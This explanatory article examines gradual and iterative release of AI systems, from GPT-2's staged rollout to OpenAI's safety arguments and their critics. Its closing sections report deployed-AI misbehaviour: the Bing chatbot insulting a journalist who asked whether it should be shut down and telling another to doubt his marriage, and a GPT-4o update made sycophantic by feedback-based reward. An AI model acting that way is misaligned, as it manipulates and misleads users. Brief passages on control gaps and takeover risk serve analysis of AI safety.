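# Gradual release of AI systems as a safety strategy

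## What is gradual release, and how did it begin?

Gradual release is the practice of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems available in steps, so that a weaker system comes out before a stronger one, or a few people use a system before everyone can. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has built much of its safety policy around a version it calls iterative deployment. Supporters argue that developers and institutions learn from each step how to handle the next, which makes gradual release safer than working in private and then releasing one very capable system. Critics doubt that a company with products to sell will pause between steps when it should, and they warn that some mistakes cannot be undone after a system is released.

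Gradual release took its present form in 2019, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by predicting one word after another. No known disaster followed the release of GPT-2, and OpenAI and one of the people who worked on GPT-2 have since publicly disagreed about why the company was so careful.

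### Steps in capability and steps in access

A release can be gradual in capability or in access. In the first case, the developer releases a weaker model before a stronger one, which limits what outsiders can do with the developer's technology in the meantime. In the second, the developer gives the same model to more people over time, perhaps starting with a few testers, then adding paying customers and finally the general public. Early users have access to the model's full abilities, so the developer limits the risk by keeping their number small and knowing who they are. Developers often combine the two approaches.

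Staged release usually means releasing one existing model, or one family of models, in steps. The developer holds back the strongest version for a while, either by publishing smaller versions first or by limiting who may use it. Iterative deployment means releasing a succession of models, each more capable than the last, and the next model may not exist yet when the current one is released. A developer doing a staged release can therefore test the model it is withholding, while one practising iterative deployment has to infer from the current model what the next will be like.

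How much of a release a developer can undo depends on where the model runs. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can monitor the traffic, cut off an abusive customer, or restore an earlier version after finding a fault (called a rollback). A developer that publishes open weights gives up all of these controls. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, train it further and remove its safety features.

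*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who draft technical standards, lists the publication or theft of a model's weights as a source of risk in its own right, because the developer can no longer decommission the model. It describes a gradual release that starts with a few selected businesses using a hosted service, where the developer can update or shut down every running copy with little disruption. The developer may later release the weights if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk, but this step, unlike the earlier ones, cannot be reversed.

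*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) offers a finer scale, with six levels of release. Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, based the scale on how developers released systems announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, though the developer may announce that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
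| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each stage, over a set period | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | A programming interface (API) for queries and sometimes for further training | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All components, including the training data | BLOOM |

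More open releases make it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system and leave less power concentrated in a few large companies, but they give the developer less control over harmful uses. The staged level fits a little awkwardly among the others because it describes a change in access over time rather than a fixed degree of access. Stability AI, for example, planned to move its image generator Stable Diffusion from hosted access to open weights in 2022, but someone leaked the weights twelve days after the hosted release. Developers can also restrict hosted, API or downloadable access to approved users. Solaiman considers such restrictions unreliable for downloads because approved users can share the files.

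Solaiman placed each system on the scale by how it was first released, so GPT-2 counts as staged even though anyone can download it today. The timelines that accompany the scale show that openness was the norm until GPT-2, and that closed or limited releases became more common afterwards, especially among large companies.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

*Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, but OpenAI, then a small research laboratory in San Francisco, declined to release the full model. It had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on 8 million web pages, and could write coherent text for a page or more. A good sample took a few tries, and even on subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit, only about half the attempts were reasonable. Sometimes it wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI nevertheless worried that people would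 use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

So the company published a much smaller version, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text from the model. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure it was right. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work, but argued that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications.

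Opinion split at once over whether OpenAI should release the full model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Its author therefore took no reassurance from the comparison with Photoshop, an earlier tool for faking media that had not brought society down. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay on the website of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made the case for release, mainly because that side had received little careful thought; its author did not claim to know which side was right. Others called the affair a publicity stunt.

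The February announcement contained no plan to release larger versions in sequence, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May, defining it as the gradual release of a family of models over time, so that people could study the models and judge the effects of each stage. The version with 124 million parameters had come out in February. One with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI's first posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

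OpenAI said that for the May release it had considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each model size, how much human labour that took, what uses and misuses had been found, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and how soon others were likely to build and publish something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the one it was about to release. It also said it was still uncertain about some of these factors.

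OpenAI used the time between stages for research. It watched for signs of malicious use and published text samples from all four model sizes, roughly 250,000 for each model and setting, so that others could study how to recognise machine-written text before they had the larger models. It also shared the unreleased models with four research institutions under a legal agreement. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how terrorists and extremists could use the model, the University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether detectors still work after someone has retrained the model on specialised text.

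### What the nine months turned up

The Cornell work had the clearest effect on a decision. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of GPT-2's better articles, as a disinformation campaign would, so the 72% figure reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models in general.

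By November the researchers had readers' scores for how convincing three sizes of the model were, on a scale of ten. The model with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the one with 774 million 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI concluded that releasing the full model would add little risk, since it was only marginally more convincing than the 774-million model, which was already public. This is how staged release is meant to work, with a measurement between two stages informing the choice about the next. But this reasoning compares each model only with its immediate predecessor, so a long enough series of small increases could bring a developer to a level of risk that it would have refused at the start.

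Detecting GPT-2's output proved harder. OpenAI trained a second, smaller language model to tell the full GPT-2's output from ordinary web text, and this classifier was right about 95% of the time. The company did not consider that accurate enough to rely on the classifier alone. In August it had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9 to 99.99% accurate. Lower accuracy can lead to many false accusations. If one in a hundred posts on a website is machine-written, and the detector is wrong 5% of the time about both human and machine text, then out of 10,000 posts it will catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 written by people. About five in six flagged posts would therefore be genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, the detector would wrongly flag about ten posts.

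Text from larger models was harder to detect, and OpenAI expected detection to get harder still as models grew. It also found that training a detector on larger models' output made the detector more accurate and robust. That finding gives some support to Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, who argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed imitators. OpenAI had partly met this objection by publishing samples and forming research partnerships, but most researchers could not generate their own text from the full model. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it was doing so to help people detect GPT-2's output.

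OpenAI found that some people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it saw no code or documentation for such schemes and no actual misuse. The Middlebury researchers showed, however, that misuse was possible. They retrained GPT-2 on four bodies of ideological writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist), and the resulting models could generate propaganda for each ideology.

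OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had publicly released a full-size model. Later that month, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that Cohen had recreated an open-source version. He had recently been a student, which suggests that the barrier to replication was low. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told the magazine that staged release had not been particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent. A few organisations took up the idea. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of their text generator, Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a version of its model that matched what was already public.

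By November, language models larger than GPT-2 were already in circulation. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case. The final wait of about three months is therefore unlikely to have kept a dangerous ability from the world, since anyone who wanted a comparable model could get one elsewhere. Any protection from the delay would have come in the spring and early summer.

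Even for those months, the evidence is thin. The absence of known harm could equally mean that the model was too weak to be worth misusing, that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that nobody noticed the misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Nobody released the full model in February 2019, so there is no immediate release to compare the outcome with. The case does show that a developer can hold back a finished model for nine months, let outsiders examine it, and change its mind based on what they find, but it does not show whether doing so made anyone safer.

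### The dispute of 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasted two views of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all intellectual work, would arrive. On the older view, AGI would come in a sudden leap, and developers could not learn from slightly weaker systems first. They could only practise for it, by treating the models of the day with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which is how OpenAI said it had approached GPT-2. The company had since come to see AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, where developers learn to make the next system safe by using the current one.

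Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, accused the company of rewriting history. In a reply quoted in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he wrote that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. By his account, OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, many security experts had thanked it for its caution, and none of this had rested on a belief in a sudden leap. He was more troubled by the burden of proof he saw in the new account, under which concerns count as alarmist until someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called that "a very dangerous mentality" for advanced systems.

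The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage on the question of motive. In its February announcement, OpenAI justified the decision by citing the risk of deceptive, biased and abusive text at scale. It made no argument there about a leap to AGI, and it expected safety concerns to grow over time. However, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that year that a field hoping to build AGI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating them. That does sound like practice, but people can practise for a danger they expect to arrive slowly, so the remark does not show that OpenAI expected a leap.

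Brundage's account simplifies the timeline, since the plan to release progressively larger versions dates from May, not from the original announcement. OpenAI's 2025 post also contained an error, which the company seems to have corrected. An early text read that OpenAI "didn't release the model", while the later text reads "initially didn't release". *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), preserves the early wording. Mowshowitz thought that the worries about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, because critics had demanded immediate open release of the full model when nobody knew what its effects would be. The effects turned out to be minor, and in his view the point of iterative deployment is to find that out while the developer can still switch the model off.

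OpenAI could not withdraw a version of GPT-2 after releasing it, because at every stage it published weights that anyone could download and keep. It could only withhold the next version, and it said in August that a partner's findings or malicious use of the third model might lead it to do that.

Clark has since become more critical of the episode. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) recalled "wild-eyed technologists" who used a then-powerful model to make very confident claims about safety and policy. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, he called it a big problem when people use imagined future risks to justify present policy. He still stood by the recommendation that governments should systematically monitor what AI systems can do and how they spread.

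It is also unclear how far the GPT-2 example applies to later models. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and differ little, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another. OpenAI could release GPT-2 in small steps because it had trained intermediate sizes of the model. Each stage had between two and three times as many parameters as the one before, whereas the full model had more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. A developer that has trained only one large model can be gradual only about who gets to use it.

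## Why would releasing in steps be safer than waiting?

OpenAI makes two independent claims for releasing AI systems in steps. The first is that people and institutions need time to get used to powerful AI, and cope better with a series of small changes than with one large one. The second is that users find faults that a developer's tests missed, so a developer learns how to make the next system safe by deploying the current one. Mądry (2023) briefly made both claims in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, written for a US Senate forum. He wrote that iterative deployment lets the company learn from the misuse it observes, while society comes to understand AI and prepare for it.

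### Time for society to adjust

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks firsthand, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. OpenAI added that people can also work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". The firsthand experience matters to this argument because a legislature could, in principle, read reports about a model without the company releasing it. In *Our approach to AI safety*, published that April, OpenAI maintained that people had joined the discussion more effectively because they had tried the tools.

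The company's chief executive has since restated the claim more broadly. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that society has to contend with, understand and integrate each successive level of AI capability, and that this takes time. He also wants to keep a handful of companies from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That is a reason to give many people access, but it concerns who holds power and would apply even if nobody learned anything from gradual release.

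Altman presented iterative deployment as part of a wider effort at resilience, which includes defences against new pathogens and the use of AI to secure important software. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI's early team thought that a good outcome depended mainly on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, now considers alignment only part of what is needed. It compares AI with fire and electricity, which societies also had to learn to live with, but concedes that AI's speed is a critical difference, noting that resilience to fire took millennia. This concession is awkward for the claim about society, because releasing in steps helps only if there is enough time between the steps to respond.

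Formal modelling gives some support to the idea that the pace of a transition matters even when its end point is fixed. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy that can retrain only so many workers at once. Displaced workers queue for retraining, each new arrival lengthens the wait for the others, and some give up looking for work. In the main scenario, shortening the transition by 70% raises from 8% to 26% the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force and stay out. The faster transition matches the slower one in welfare only if full adoption raises labour productivity by a further 7.2%.

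These figures come from a model and depend on its assumption about how many people the economy can retrain. They also describe how fast employers adopt AI, which a developer's release schedule only partly determines. A developer that releases every AI system as soon as it is ready could speed up adoption. The figures therefore support a slow transition more clearly than they support frequent releases.

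### Faults that only use reveals

The engineering claim starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI spent more than six months working on GPT-4's safety between the end of training and the public release, but it wrote in April 2023 that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. The company therefore tests a model and releases it to a small group. It watches what people do with the model, improves the safeguards and lets in more people, then applies what it has learned to the next model. This process depends on people using the model through OpenAI's own servers.

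OpenAI also said in both of its 2023 statements that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. That is a reason to build capable models, but it does not follow that the company should release them. A developer can study its strongest model privately, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for those six months. It needs a public release only to learn how people will use the model, including those trying to cause harm.

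### What the argument assumes

Neither claim holds automatically. Between them they depend on five premises:

1. AI progresses roughly continuously, so each system is only somewhat more capable than the last.
2. Faults in weaker systems resemble those in stronger ones, so a lesson learned now will still be useful later.
3. Society can bear the harm that each step causes.
4. Developers and institutions act on what they have learned before the next step arrives.
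5. Releasing a system does not itself shorten the time before more dangerous systems appear.

Both claims assume that progress is roughly continuous and that people can recover from the harm each step causes. If a system is far more capable than its predecessor, engineers and the public have had no practice with anything like it. If one step does irreparable damage, people learn from it too late to prevent that damage or repair it.

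Whether later models share the faults of earlier ones matters mostly for what engineers learn from each release. OpenAI's 2025 post on safety and alignment described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future systems and new ways of training them. What society learns depends much less on that similarity. For example, a teacher who finds out that a polished essay no longer proves that a student wrote it knows something that will stay true whatever faults the next model has.

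Both claims also hold only if someone acts on the lessons in time. In the engineering case, the developer finds the fault, repairs it and chooses the date of the next release, so it could wait until the repair is finished. Legislatures, courts, schools and employers have to do most of society's adjusting, but they do not set the release date. The claim about society is therefore more fragile, even though it sounds more modest.

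The claim that releasing in steps provides time to adjust would also be weakened most if releases sped up the race between developers. The engineering claim could still hold on a faster schedule, provided that the developer finished its repairs.

### A fault at level three and a fault at level ten

As an example with invented numbers, suppose AI capability runs from level one to level ten, and a certain fault shows up only in public use, never in laboratory tests. The fault would do 1 unit of harm at level one, and the harm doubles with each level, reaching 4 units at level three and 512 at level ten. One developer releases a system at every level, while another works in private and releases only the level-ten system.

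| The fault | Harm with a release at every level | Harm with a single release at level ten |
|---|---|---|
| First shows at level three, and the developer repairs it at once | 4 | 512 |
| First shows at level three, and the developer never repairs it | 1,020 | 512 |
| First shows at level ten | 512 | 512 |

When the fault first shows at level three and the developer repairs it, stepwise release causes 1/128 of the harm that a single release would. When the fault first shows at level ten, stepwise release does not help, because the nine earlier systems had no fault to find. In the middle row, the developer keeps releasing systems without repairing the fault, so the harm recurs at every level from three to ten and adds up to almost twice what a single release would have caused.

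Now suppose there are ten faults, and a different one first appears at each level. A developer that releases at every level and repairs each fault as it appears causes 1,023 units of harm, compared with 5,120 for a single release. Releasing in steps prevents four-fifths of the harm, but half of what remains comes from the fault that first appears at level ten. A developer can therefore have a good record at the lower levels while most of the remaining danger lies at the top.

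Larger steps can also increase the harm from a fault. If the developer releases levels one to four and then jumps to level ten, a fault that would have appeared at level five does 512 units of harm instead of 16.

The example favors gradual release by assuming that private testing finds nothing. If the second developer could find the level-three fault in its own laboratory, it would repair the fault before anyone outside was harmed, and waiting would cause less harm from that fault than gradual release. On the other hand, the example leaves out any benefit the nine earlier systems bring their users.

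### The continuous and the discontinuous world

In 2025, OpenAI contrasted a sudden leap to AGI with a series of steadily more useful systems. In the first case, which it calls a discontinuous world, AI goes from, say, level three straight to level ten. In the second, a continuous world, AI passes through the levels in between, and OpenAI wrote that there "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In its view, people who expected a sudden leap saw the public release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while people who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

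OpenAI had held the continuous view for at least two years before the post presented it as a change of mind. In February 2023, the company wrote that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence".

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is more exact than OpenAI about what AI progress is supposed to be continuous with. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that capability will not make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow without jumps. The report cites studies in which a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase data, computing power and parameters over six orders of magnitude. It also cites work finding that average scores across many tests are fairly predictable from computing power.

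None of this evidence is about whether capability grows smoothly over time. DeepMind's report uses an estimate that the computation in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. It separately assumes that AI could automate research and so accelerate its own development. If research effort rises sharply, capability can pass through every level from three to ten too quickly for anyone to repair anything along the way.

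*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same worry as a gap between the capability of AI at a given moment and the capability of the people and safeguards that have to control it. If AI capability grows faster than control does, the gap widens, even if neither changes suddenly. The paper cautions that a widening gap may still be small and may never reach the point at which control fails. For gradual release, though, this means that the claim about society depends on progress being both continuous and slow compared with the institutions that must respond.

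In 2023, OpenAI judged that a slower takeoff, meaning a slower rise to very powerful AI, would be easier to make safe. But it expected the transition to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages", even if it began slowly. On that forecast, society would have the least time to adjust at the end, when it would need that time most.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a sharp reply to OpenAI's 2025 post. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* accuses OpenAI of doublespeak about timing, though it gives its author's views and does not speak for the whole institute. Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend in past data, and even a predictable trend can be extremely fast. OpenAI's post predicted a world that differs more from today's than today's does from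 the world of the 1500s. The essay takes this to mean that centuries of change will fit into a few years. This is slightly stronger than OpenAI's claim that the transformation would *start* within a few years, but OpenAI did not say how long it would then take.

Mowshowitz, the blogger whose commentary preserved the early wording about GPT-2, also doubts the continuous view. He thinks several of OpenAI's releases since GPT-2, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, already felt like jumps. He worries most that a safety method can stop working at some level of capability even if capability has grown smoothly. Such a failure is also likely to come when it is most dangerous, because growth in capability causes both the failure and the danger. He still supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, provided developers also use it to find out when to stop.

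### Is uncertainty a reason to wait?

OpenAI lists "embracing uncertainty" among its principles, meaning that it learns from systems in use as well as from theory. The MIRI essay treats the same uncertainty as a reason to wait, arguing that if there is a decent chance superintelligence would kill everyone, developers should not build it until they know how to avoid that. It also rejects the idea that theory without new experiments is unscientific. It argues that the past 50,000 years already support the principle that more intelligent minds have a great advantage over less intelligent ones, citing the many large animals that died out around the time humans reached their regions. People could test the principle further by building AI systems smarter than themselves and competing with them, but the essay argues that "we aren't obliged by scientific honor to run the experiment anyway".

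The author also objects to where OpenAI places the burden of proof. OpenAI hopes more capable AI will help solve alignment, but admits this is not yet proven. Nobody knows whether a system able to do that would arrive before or after one able to cause a catastrophe, or whether the two thresholds are different. The author thinks a company taking such a gamble should have to show that it is safe, and likens OpenAI's appeal to uncertainty to old advertisements in which tobacco and oil companies stressed what science did not yet know.

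OpenAI's best argument for releasing in steps is that predictions based on theory alone have been poor. It wrote in 2023 that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made "planning in a vacuum very difficult". The fears about GPT-2 are one example. OpenAI also reported that during the first two years in which outside developers could use its models through its programming interface, misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. A company that had designed all its safeguards in advance would have spent much of its effort on the wrong dangers.

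This is a good reason to want evidence from use, but it only partly answers MIRI's argument. The failed predictions were about fairly weak systems, and discovering the errors did little harm. We can learn much less from them about a system whose first serious fault could leave no chance to recover. A developer that expects any harm from the next release to be tolerable is also making a prediction, and the poor record of past predictions is as much a reason to doubt the developer as to doubt the pessimists.

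The two sides also compare gradual release with different alternatives. OpenAI's argument is strong against building up to level ten in private and then releasing the result. MIRI's author wants developers not to build the level-ten system until they know how to make it safe, and if they don't build it, its faults can't harm anyone. Both developers in the ten-level example reach level ten, so the example gives no reason to prefer gradual release to holding off on building the system.

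OpenAI needs other arguments there. In 2023 it wrote that stopping AI development forever was neither possible nor desirable, because the benefits of AGI would be so great. The MIRI essay does not ask for that, and argues that there are paths between never building superintelligence and building it as fast as possible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has offered a more pressing reason. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, he wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI. He added that racing ahead whatever the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. His argument depends on others building dangerous systems anyway. It supports building quickly but leaves open whether release should be gradual.

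Waiting can also be a way of learning. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo model a firm that decides, period by period, how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad for society. The firm learns by doing, because a larger scale reveals more of the technology's effects. It also learns by waiting, because some effects take time to appear at any scale. Learning by doing is risky because the firm in the model can never scale back down, while waiting delays the benefits. But a firm that holds back this year can stay at a small scale if bad news arrives next year.

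The firm in the model may also be more eager than society to go ahead, because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that success is worth 10 to both society and the firm, and that failure costs society 10 but the firm only 5. If the chance of success is 40%, society can expect to lose 2 by going ahead, while the firm can expect to gain 1. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator who does not know what the firm knows or wants gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the firm can scale up in each period. The regulator sets each cap based on the evidence so far.

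Such a cap is also a form of gradual release, but someone other than the developer controls the pace. The model is stricter than reality in one respect, because a developer can sometimes roll back a hosted AI system. The model gives reason to doubt that a developer learns only when it moves forward, though it does not settle how fast the steps for AI should be.

### When OpenAI would change course

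In February 2023, OpenAI wrote that "the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployments" could shift at some point, in which case "we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". Its examples of downsides were empowering malicious actors, causing social and economic disruption, and accelerating an unsafe race. These examples show that the company knew release could reduce the time to prepare as well as provide it. But the statement gives no measure of the balance and no threshold, so outsiders cannot tell from it when OpenAI ought to change its plans.

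According to the 2025 post, if a model's risks became unacceptable even given its benefits, OpenAI would probably test the model in secure settings while looking for ways to reduce those risks. It might then release the model only to trusted users or into restricted environments, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Releasing only the tools would remove much of the engineering reason for release, because the public would no longer be using the system whose faults the developer needs to find.

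In April 2026, Altman called iterative deployment only one of OpenAI's safety strategies. He expected periods in which the company would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is closer to MIRI's position than anything in the 2025 post, but he did not say which problems would count or who would decide whether they had been solved.

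In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a method that uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards. It stressed that it had not paused all research, all training or its products for customers. These steps slowed training, but the 2023 condition was about deployment, and OpenAI's deployment plans had not changed.

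## What have developers learned from use that tests missed?

Anyone can check the engineering claim against published accounts of faults that OpenAI and Microsoft found only after people started using their systems. Most of these accounts come from the companies, which decide what to disclose and have some interest in showing that release taught them something. The main exception is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, because journalists and users left their own record of its faults, which differs from the company's account.

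### Misuse of GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting developers and researchers use GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through its programming interface, starting with a private trial. OpenAI reviewed what customers planned to build and limited how much text they could generate. Unlike GPT-2, GPT-3 stayed on OpenAI's servers, so staff could look for misuse.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022) reports that the company had designed its usage rules and detection systems mainly to counter influence operations, meaning organised campaigns to sway opinion with misleading political content, and malware written with Codex, its model for computer code. It then caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not thought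 of some of these uses and had not expected others to be so common.

One of OpenAI's original safeguards for GPT-3 was a cap on the length of its output, because people in past influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. When OpenAI ran a pilot study of longer texts with a few customers, it found that the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It came to believe that short posts that spread or draw attention to misleading content could be the greater risk.

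OpenAI also found that academic test sets were a poor guide to the misuse it was seeing. Some measured a single narrow bias, such as bias about occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike anything a customer would write. The company built its own measures of toxic output and its own classifiers for content that broke its rules, and used both to clean the training data of later models.

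This is a fair example of use correcting a forecast, but the count covers only the misuse that OpenAI detected. Spam may look more common than propaganda partly because an advertisement for a miracle cure is easier to recognise than a well-run propaganda account. OpenAI released no incident statistics with the post, though it said it was looking for ways to share some. It also admitted a shortcoming that it could have discovered without customers. It had filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it at first saw the model as a research project and not a product.

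### Bing's long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. According to *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of its safety work, testing had begun the previous summer. Specialists tried to provoke harmful output (known as red teaming), first from the model alone and then, over many rounds, from the finished product. Microsoft also built an automated test in which one program played a user and GPT-4 labelled the results. The program followed templates experts had written for conversations likely to turn harmful. The company then opened a limited preview to people on a waiting list.

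Some users of Microsoft's chatbot soon had very odd conversations with it. *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired* (Allyn, 2023) describes two. When Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press asked the chatbot whether Microsoft should shut it down, it repeatedly insulted his looks and compared him to Hitler. It told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he did not really love his spouse.

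Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* traced the trouble to sessions of fifteen or more questions. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it also tended to reply in the user's tone. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Allyn that nobody had quite predicted such use. His colleagues had not held hours-long conversations with the chatbot about personal matters while developing it.

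As a remedy, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced a limit of five turns per session and fifty per day, a turn being one question and one reply. Microsoft soon raised the session limit to six and said it intended to raise it further. The cap kept most users away from the fault but did not remove it from the model. Microsoft noted that only about 1% of conversations ran to fifty messages or more, but the preview had about a million testers by the end of the month. If each had held just one conversation, about 10,000 conversations would have been that long.

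Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) pairs that remark with a complaint that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, more than two months before the launch. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models, under the code name Sydney. The user reported that Sydney had become rude and called them "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they closely resemble the ones Roose and others received.

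Microsoft's managers seem to have missed the warning or underrated it. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) describes a support worker on the forum who did not understand the complaint. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, at first wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later conceded that his team had missed some cases. The Star (2023), however, reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its chatbot models to fix such aggressive replies. Either the company launched Bing with a known fault that it had not fully fixed, or earlier users had found the fault and nobody responsible had read their reports. The second possibility damages the engineering claim as much as the first, because a developer cannot learn from complaints it does not read.

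### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's clearest example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update, one of several since the model's launch, was meant to make better use of user feedback, remembered details about users and more recent data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it made the model sycophantic, meaning inclined to please users at the expense of honesty. GPT-4o began to flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse.

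The sycophancy came from how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI had added a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

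OpenAI's checks before launch gave conflicting results. Its offline evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of questions without involving users, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. But OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, and some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly uneasy about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured it. OpenAI launched the new version because the evaluations and A/B test looked good, and later said this was "the wrong call".

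The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message, to reduce the damage. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation. In that post, the company blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, found the post "relatively thin", though he thought it notable that OpenAI had published anything.

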